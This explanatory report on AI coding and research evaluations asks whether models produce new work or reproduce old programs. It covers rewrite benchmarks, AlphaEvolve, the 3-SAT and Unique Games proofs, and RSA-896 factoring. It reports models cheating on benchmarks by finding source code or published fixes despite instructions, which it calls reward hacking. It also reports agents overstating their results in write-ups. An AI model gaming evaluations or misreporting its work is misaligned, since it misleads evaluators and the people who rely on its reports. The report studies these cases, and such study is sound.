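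The finished programs were also clearly not verbatim copies of the originals. Among versions that passed at least three-quarters of the tests, the typical one had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while its original had 3,068 lines in 15. The different design is not necessarily a good one, because putting nearly everything into a few files would make the programs harder to maintain.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks, suggests why having read a program's code may not help a model much in getting from the program's behaviour back to the code. Models trained on a statement in one direction often cannot answer the question in reverse. For instance, a model may correctly name someone's mother but fail to name the mother's child. This explanation rests on an analogy, not an experiment, and Vetto develops such tasks commercially, but it would fit Epoch AI's results.

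Looking up an answer is a separate problem from remembering it, and easier to prevent. When Yang and colleagues gave models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly by finding the source code. The judges disagreed on about half the tasks, so the true rate is uncertain. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined a benchmark of real bugs that programmers had already fixed. Opus 4.8 had found the published fix in 63% of its successes, and its score fell sharply once Jain's team blocked access to the internet and the project's history.

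### Tasks with no old program

Evaluators can avoid both problems by writing new tasks. In DeepSWE, models must build features that nobody had added to existing projects, and people wrote both the tasks and the tests. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 58%. No model could have memorised these solutions, but the ideas behind them may be old. One task is to let users of ABS, a small language, select every second or third item in a list by writing `value[start:end:step]`, as Python users have done for decades.

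*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) removes the existing project too. Agents build 17 web products from a series of 241 feature requests, and another agent then tries each finished product in a browser, as a user would. The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely. Across three releases of one model family, the share of publicly released products that worked at the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%. Replit, the company behind the benchmark, sells a service of this kind and uses the results to choose its models. The benchmark's products imitate widely used software, so building them also calls for adaptation.

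### Reconstructing video games

In 2026, hobbyists used AI agents to decompile commercial video games, which means reconstructing their source code from the finished programs. In the strictest form of decompilation, the agent writes C code for one function, compiles it with the compiler and settings that the game's developers used, and compares the resulting machine code with the original byte by byte. If every byte matches, the function does exactly what the original did, and nobody has to choose test inputs. If not, the agent can see which instructions differ, which gives it far more information than a failed test would.

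A match doesn't recover the original text, because compilers often turn `x * 2` and `x + x` into the same instructions, and the developers' comments and most of their names are permanently lost.

In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues prevented decompilation by letting agents run the original program but not read its machine code. Any program with the right behaviour passes ProgramBench, whereas a matching decompilation must compile to the same instructions as the original. Matching decompilation can be very hard, and if a game's source code never became public, the model can't have memorised it. But the result isn't new, because the game's developers made all the design decisions years ago. Difficulty and a lack of memorisation are therefore not enough to show that a solution is new.

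### Whether a system that reproduces can do anything else

How a model handles a request for a familiar program is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar problem. A model's work often does resemble existing work, as Lattner showed for the compiler, but the common conclusion that the model cannot do new work does not follow. Lattner himself studied GCC and built a C compiler that accepts the same language, and nobody concludes that he could not have designed anything else.

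The argument would be better supported if models' success fell steeply on unfamiliar problems while human engineers kept succeeding, with difficulty, tools and time held constant. The first EsoLang-Bench results seemed to show this pattern, but it did not hold once agents had an interpreter and more attempts. The argument would also be stronger if models succeeded mainly on programs they had memorised, but MirrorCode's results do not show this.

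One counterexample comes from TIS-100, a puzzle game in which players program a grid of 12 processors, each with room for 15 lines of code. The game scores each solution on its running time and the number of processors and instructions it uses. Players have spent ten years improving their solutions and posting them on a public leaderboard. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models the manual but not the leaderboard, and up to 45 minutes for each of 55 puzzles.

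A solution counted as new if no player's solution equalled or beat it on all three scores. Suppose players have one solution that takes 100 steps with 5 processors and 20 instructions, and another that takes 80 steps with 7 processors and 30 instructions. A solution with 90 steps, 6 processors and 25 instructions would count, because the first takes more steps and the second uses more processors and instructions. The models found 133 such solutions across 18 puzzles, and three of these solutions set outright speed records. The models could not have copied them from the leaderboard, because Wincon compared them with a copy saved before the experiment and no entry in it equalled or beat any of them on all three scores.

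Most of the 133 are new compromises between the three scores, a modest kind of novelty, and are probably new combinations of known tricks. The best models still scored only about 78 overall, on a scale where 100 means matching the players' records. Within days, players had improved most of the models' solutions.

This refutes the claim that models can only reproduce existing solutions, but it doesn't refute Lattner's narrower point. The game measures every solution automatically, so the models always received feedback on whether a change was an improvement. Someone designing a new kind of database first has to decide what would make it better than the existing ones, and none of these evaluations requires a model to do that.

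## What AI has engineered that was new

Since 2025, AI has produced many new results that a computer can check, but it has done much worse where experts have to judge the work. An unsolved problem has no old program to copy, but a computer can sometimes still check an answer by timing a new program or verifying each step of a proof. It can't easily judge whether a research idea is worth publishing, or whether a new system will suit the people who have to run it for ten years.

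### AlphaEvolve's search for better programs

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it has two main parts. A language model takes some of the best programs found so far and writes altered versions of them. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs and scores each version. The system repeats this many times, keeping the versions that score well.

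One of AlphaEvolve's first uses was in Google's data centres, where software decides which machine should run each job. Suppose machine A has 8 free processors and 2 gigabytes of free memory, and machine B has 4 free processors and 4 gigabytes. A new job needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes. If it goes to A, it uses all of A's remaining memory, so no other job can start there and 6 processors sit idle. If it goes to B, both machines still have room. AlphaEvolve can start with a simple rule for choosing the machine, try altered rules on a record of past jobs, and keep those that leave the least capacity idle.

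Google DeepMind reported that the rule AlphaEvolve found had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also made one piece of code used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists circuit design and compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's other uses.

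This is new engineering in everyday use, but its scope was narrow. AlphaEvolve replaced one rule in scheduling software that Google's engineers had already designed, and the engineers chose the problem and decided what to measure.

The evaluator must be written as carefully as the tests in a rewrite. If it measured only speed, a program that returned nothing would get the top score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve can improve code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. A programmer writes the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. The system keeps only correct programs that rank highly. It also preserves some variety, for example in the programs' length and complexity, because a slower program may contain part of a much better idea, and a search that always alters the current best program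 can get stuck.

Even experts find it hard to write down what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied specialists who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, and found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores led to valid solutions. For instance, someone who asks for the best arrangement of 20 points might get one with two points in the same place, because the request didn't require the points to be different.

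Other researchers have built open versions of the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one of them matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several more, and a forerunner of AlphaEvolve published in *Nature* in January 2024. An outside engineering team can therefore use this kind of search today if it can write a good evaluator.

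### An algorithm for 3-SAT

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that a widely used hypothesis had ruled out. It solves 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a formula like this one comes out true:

$$(a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor d)$$

Each bracket holds three conditions, at least one of which must be true. The sign $\lnot$ means "not". Making $a$ and $c$ true satisfies the formula, whatever $b$ and $d$ are. Solvers that compare an old and a new program often turn the comparison into a formula of this kind, in which each variable is one bit of the input.

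The obvious method is to try every combination. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$, so each extra variable doubles the work. Better methods reduce the factor, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that none can remove it entirely. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that there is some $c > 0$ for which every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a less important factor, as:

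$$2^{O\left(n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}$$

The fraction shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so no fixed $c$ works and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI published a machine-checked proof in Lean, and other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October. The model wrote 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. According to the page that carries the paper, people understand "some parts" of it.

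People had posed the question 27 years earlier, so the models did not have to identify what was worth finding. But they had no solution to copy, and the hypothesis implied that none existed.

### Why the new algorithm is no use in practice

The fraction in the formula shrinks extremely slowly. If the logarithms are to base 2 and hidden constants are ignored, it equals 1 for a problem with $2^{16}$, or 65,536, variables:

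$$\frac{\log\log 2^{16}}{\sqrt{\log 2^{16}}} = \frac{4}{4} = 1$$

At that size, the formula gives no improvement over trying every combination. For $2^{64}$ variables, the fraction is 6/8, or 0.75. It reaches one half only at $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) variables, and no computer could store a problem that large.

The hidden constants further limit the algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version starts to do anything cleverer than trying every combination only at $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the brackets in the formula), a number with 39,457 digits. On every input that fits in a real computer, the algorithm is an exhaustive search.

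Practical solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a rule against that combination. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method. The result also offers nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

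Galactic algorithms are methods that beat others only on impossibly large inputs. Many of them are for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training AI models. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the school method takes about $n^3$ steps to multiply two square matrices with $n$ rows. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch describes how Google DeepMind lowered the best known exponent to 2.37117 in August 2026. OpenAI reached 2.25 in October and later proved that calculations built from ordinary arithmetic cannot achieve a lower exponent.

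The exponent does not include the cost of each step. If the new method takes $C n^{2.25}$ steps, it wins only when:

$$C n^{2.25} < n^3 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > C^{4/3}$$

If $C$ were a billion, each matrix would need more than a trillion rows, and so more than $10^{24}$ numbers, before the new method saved time. AlphaEvolve's results avoid this problem because its evaluator can time the code on the machine that will run it. An owner who reads that AI has found a faster algorithm should ask how much time it saves on data the size of the company's own.

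### A construction nobody had tried

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems with many rules that cannot all hold at once. Suppose someone has to colour the towns on a map, and each road has a rule by which the colour of the town at one end determines the colour of the town at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, they can easily find a colouring by choosing a colour for one town, following the roads to colour the rest, and starting again with another colour if two rules clash. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is extremely hard to tell a map on which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one on which only 1% can.

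Many practical problems, such as dividing a network in two, are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers use approximate methods. A proof of the conjecture shows that for many of these problems, no fast method can do better than the standard approximate one.

OpenAI published its model's proof on 6 October 2026. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the proof had spread in September, and that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. In her first reactions, she said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough repetition to reveal errors. Earlier attempts had used several known codes, which Moshkovitz knew well.

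The proof counts strongly against the idea that models only recombine what they have read. But Moshkovitz called the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help, and said its citations were often irrelevant. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, so it is correct whether or not people follow it. An engineering design that nobody understands is less useful, because its owner will have to repair and change it.

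The Unique Games proof was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released together. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. That is remarkable for problems that experts had failed to solve, but the published successes don't mean that a model will probably solve any particular open problem.

### Factoring RSA-896 with known methods

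RSA is a widely used form of encryption. Its public key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who finds those primes can read messages encrypted with the key. To measure how hard the primes are to find, researchers try to factor numbers from a published list of challenges. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, each 135 digits long. Anyone can check the factorisation by multiplying them, which takes a fraction of a second.

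Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to running about 1,100 GPUs throughout. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the GPUs would otherwise have stood idle.

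The factors were new but came from an existing method. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, describes the 2026 results as "faster engineering, not a math break". This case resembles a rewrite more than the others do, since Claude started from working software and had to make it run somewhere else. The same website estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the usual size today, would be 35 billion times harder to break. At the efficiency of Weis's run, breaking one would take about a trillion GPU-years. Weis warned, however, that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some legacy software still uses.

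### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a method when each idea is slow to try. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the evaluation, InnovationEval, in which an agent must find a better way of training AI models. The agent's method is compared with one from a recent paper by human researchers that the agent has never seen. In that method, called SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

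The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, these methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. For someone who commissions such work, the exaggeration may be worse than the low score, because a small improvement is still useful if the agent reports it accurately.

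The comparison was hard on the agents because researchers try many ideas that fail and mostly publish those that work, so SDPO is a success picked from an unknown number of attempts. A typical research team with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO might also have fallen well short. The evaluation would have been more informative if Epoch AI had given several human teams the same task. It also compared the agents' work with only one paper, and a different paper could have given a very different percentage.

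Epoch AI also tested two newer models. They did better but did not fully solve the task, and their training had already covered SDPO, so their scores don't measure invention. To test invention, evaluators will need to use unpublished work.

### When the original authors grade the work

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

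The agents wrote all the code, ran the experiments and produced complete results without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

This design has clear advantages, since the agents could not have read the answers and the graders knew the question better than almost anyone. Kirgis and colleagues argue that ordinary peer review is a poor test because reviewers are overworked and their decisions are partly random. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they add that most other evaluations leave out much of what researchers do because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

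Two papers are too few to give a success rate, though. Even if agents could do acceptable work on 40% of such questions, they would fail on both of two randomly chosen ones 36% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.36$$

The graders had also spent months on their own answers and may have undervalued a different approach. This bias would be smaller if other experts graded the human and AI versions without knowing which was which.

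Models have improved since July. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found rapid progress in November in the abilities that AI research needs, and that those abilities are getting harder to measure. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall capability index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Not all of these tasks involved inventing something, but the results suggest that the latest models still have difficulty with loosely defined work.

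### Who chose the goal and the design

There seems to be no well-documented case yet of AI deciding what new system to build, designing it and putting it into production without people making the main choices. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule runs in production, but inside software that people designed. Carlini chose what the Claude C compiler had to do and specified part of its structure. Malis and Seibel decided to give pgrust its new query engine, and the program is still experimental.

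The lack of cases in which AI engineered something new is only weak evidence that it can't. Companies rarely publish who made each design decision, and there has been little time to test a system that an agent designed this autumn. Such a case would also be hard to recognise. If a programmer asks a model for three designs and picks one, both have contributed.

A clearer example of people leaving most of the choices to AI comes from mathematics. Jarred Sumner, who ran the Bun rewrite and is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, and left the mathematical choices to the model. Anthropic reports that the model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound, which was progress on a related question.

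Sumner could leave so much to the model because mathematicians had already defined the problem exactly. By contrast, suppose a hospital wants a new system for sending prescriptions to its pharmacy. If the network fails while a prescription is being sent, the sender can't tell whether it arrived. Sending it again may give the patient a double dose, but not sending it may leave the patient without medicine. Numbering each prescription would let the pharmacy recognise duplicates, but somebody must still decide how long to keep the numbers and what staff should do while the network is down. Those decisions depend on how the hospital works, which staff may not think to explain until they see a prototype.

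### Why the results differ so much

Common explanations are that models may lack inventiveness, may do badly when attempts are hard to check, or may fail when nobody has fully stated the goal. Differences between the cases help to tell these explanations apart.

| Case | New idea needed | Checking an attempt | Goal stated in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's scheduling rule | A modest one | Automatic | Yes, as a score | In use |
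| 3-SAT algorithm | Yes | Automatic, once in Lean | Yes | Solved |
| Unique Games proof | Yes | Automatic, once in Lean | Yes | Solved |
| RSA-896 | No | Almost instant | Yes | Solved |
| Better training method | Yes | Slow and expensive | Yes, as a score | 15% of the human gain |
| Shadow evaluations | Yes | By the papers' authors | Only as a broad question | Both rejected |

The Unique Games proof and the 3-SAT algorithm don't fit the idea that AI generally lacks inventiveness, though that idea would explain the training-method result and Lattner's finding that the C compiler followed the textbooks. Aaronson points out that OpenAI's way of reaching the exponent 2.25 for matrix multiplication also differed completely from the earlier approach. Models may be inventive in mathematics and not in engineering, but 3-SAT and matrix multiplication are problems about what computers can do, and their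 solutions are algorithms.

The cost of checking explains more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a good solution each time it tries, whatever the task. If a computer can check an attempt in a minute, the model can make 1,000 attempts in a day. If each attempt takes an expensive training run, the budget may cover only 40. The chances of at least one success are very different:

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

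Two equally inventive models could then look brilliant on one task and mediocre on the other. The 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis would have been impractical to test if each had required a week of GPU time.

Some evidence counts against this explanation too. Only some of OpenAI's 372 results came with a Lean proof, so its model could often find an argument without formal checking. The expense of experiments also doesn't explain why the agents in Epoch AI's evaluation overstated results they had already measured, and running more experiments wouldn't fix that.

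Unstated goals best explain the rejected research, but they can't be the whole explanation. It is seldom clear from a research question what would make an answer convincing or interesting enough to publish, and experienced researchers learn this from colleagues and reviews. AlphaEvolve supports this explanation, because its search could do well only after experts had spent months refining their instructions and working out what they wanted. But Epoch AI's agents had a clearly stated goal and a score to improve, and they still fell far short.

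The models also differed. Internal research models found the 3-SAT algorithms and the Unique Games proof, while Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which were available to the public. The mathematical work may have used stronger models or much more computing, which could explain part of the gap. A fair comparison would give the same model all these tasks.

Of the three explanations, the cost of checking fits the most cases, and unstated goals explain much of the rest. Experiments could test both. Researchers could give the same agent the same training problem with enough money for 40 experiments, then 400, then 4,000. If its results approached the human method's as the budget grew, the cost of checking was the main obstacle. In a shadow evaluation, the original authors could list beforehand everything an acceptable answer must contain and give the list to half the agents. If those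 agents did much better than the others, unstated goals were the problem.

An engineering team would also learn from the second experiment how much of the work is writing the list. The specialists who used AlphaEvolve needed months to do something similar for mathematical problems, which are easier to define than a hospital's prescriptions.
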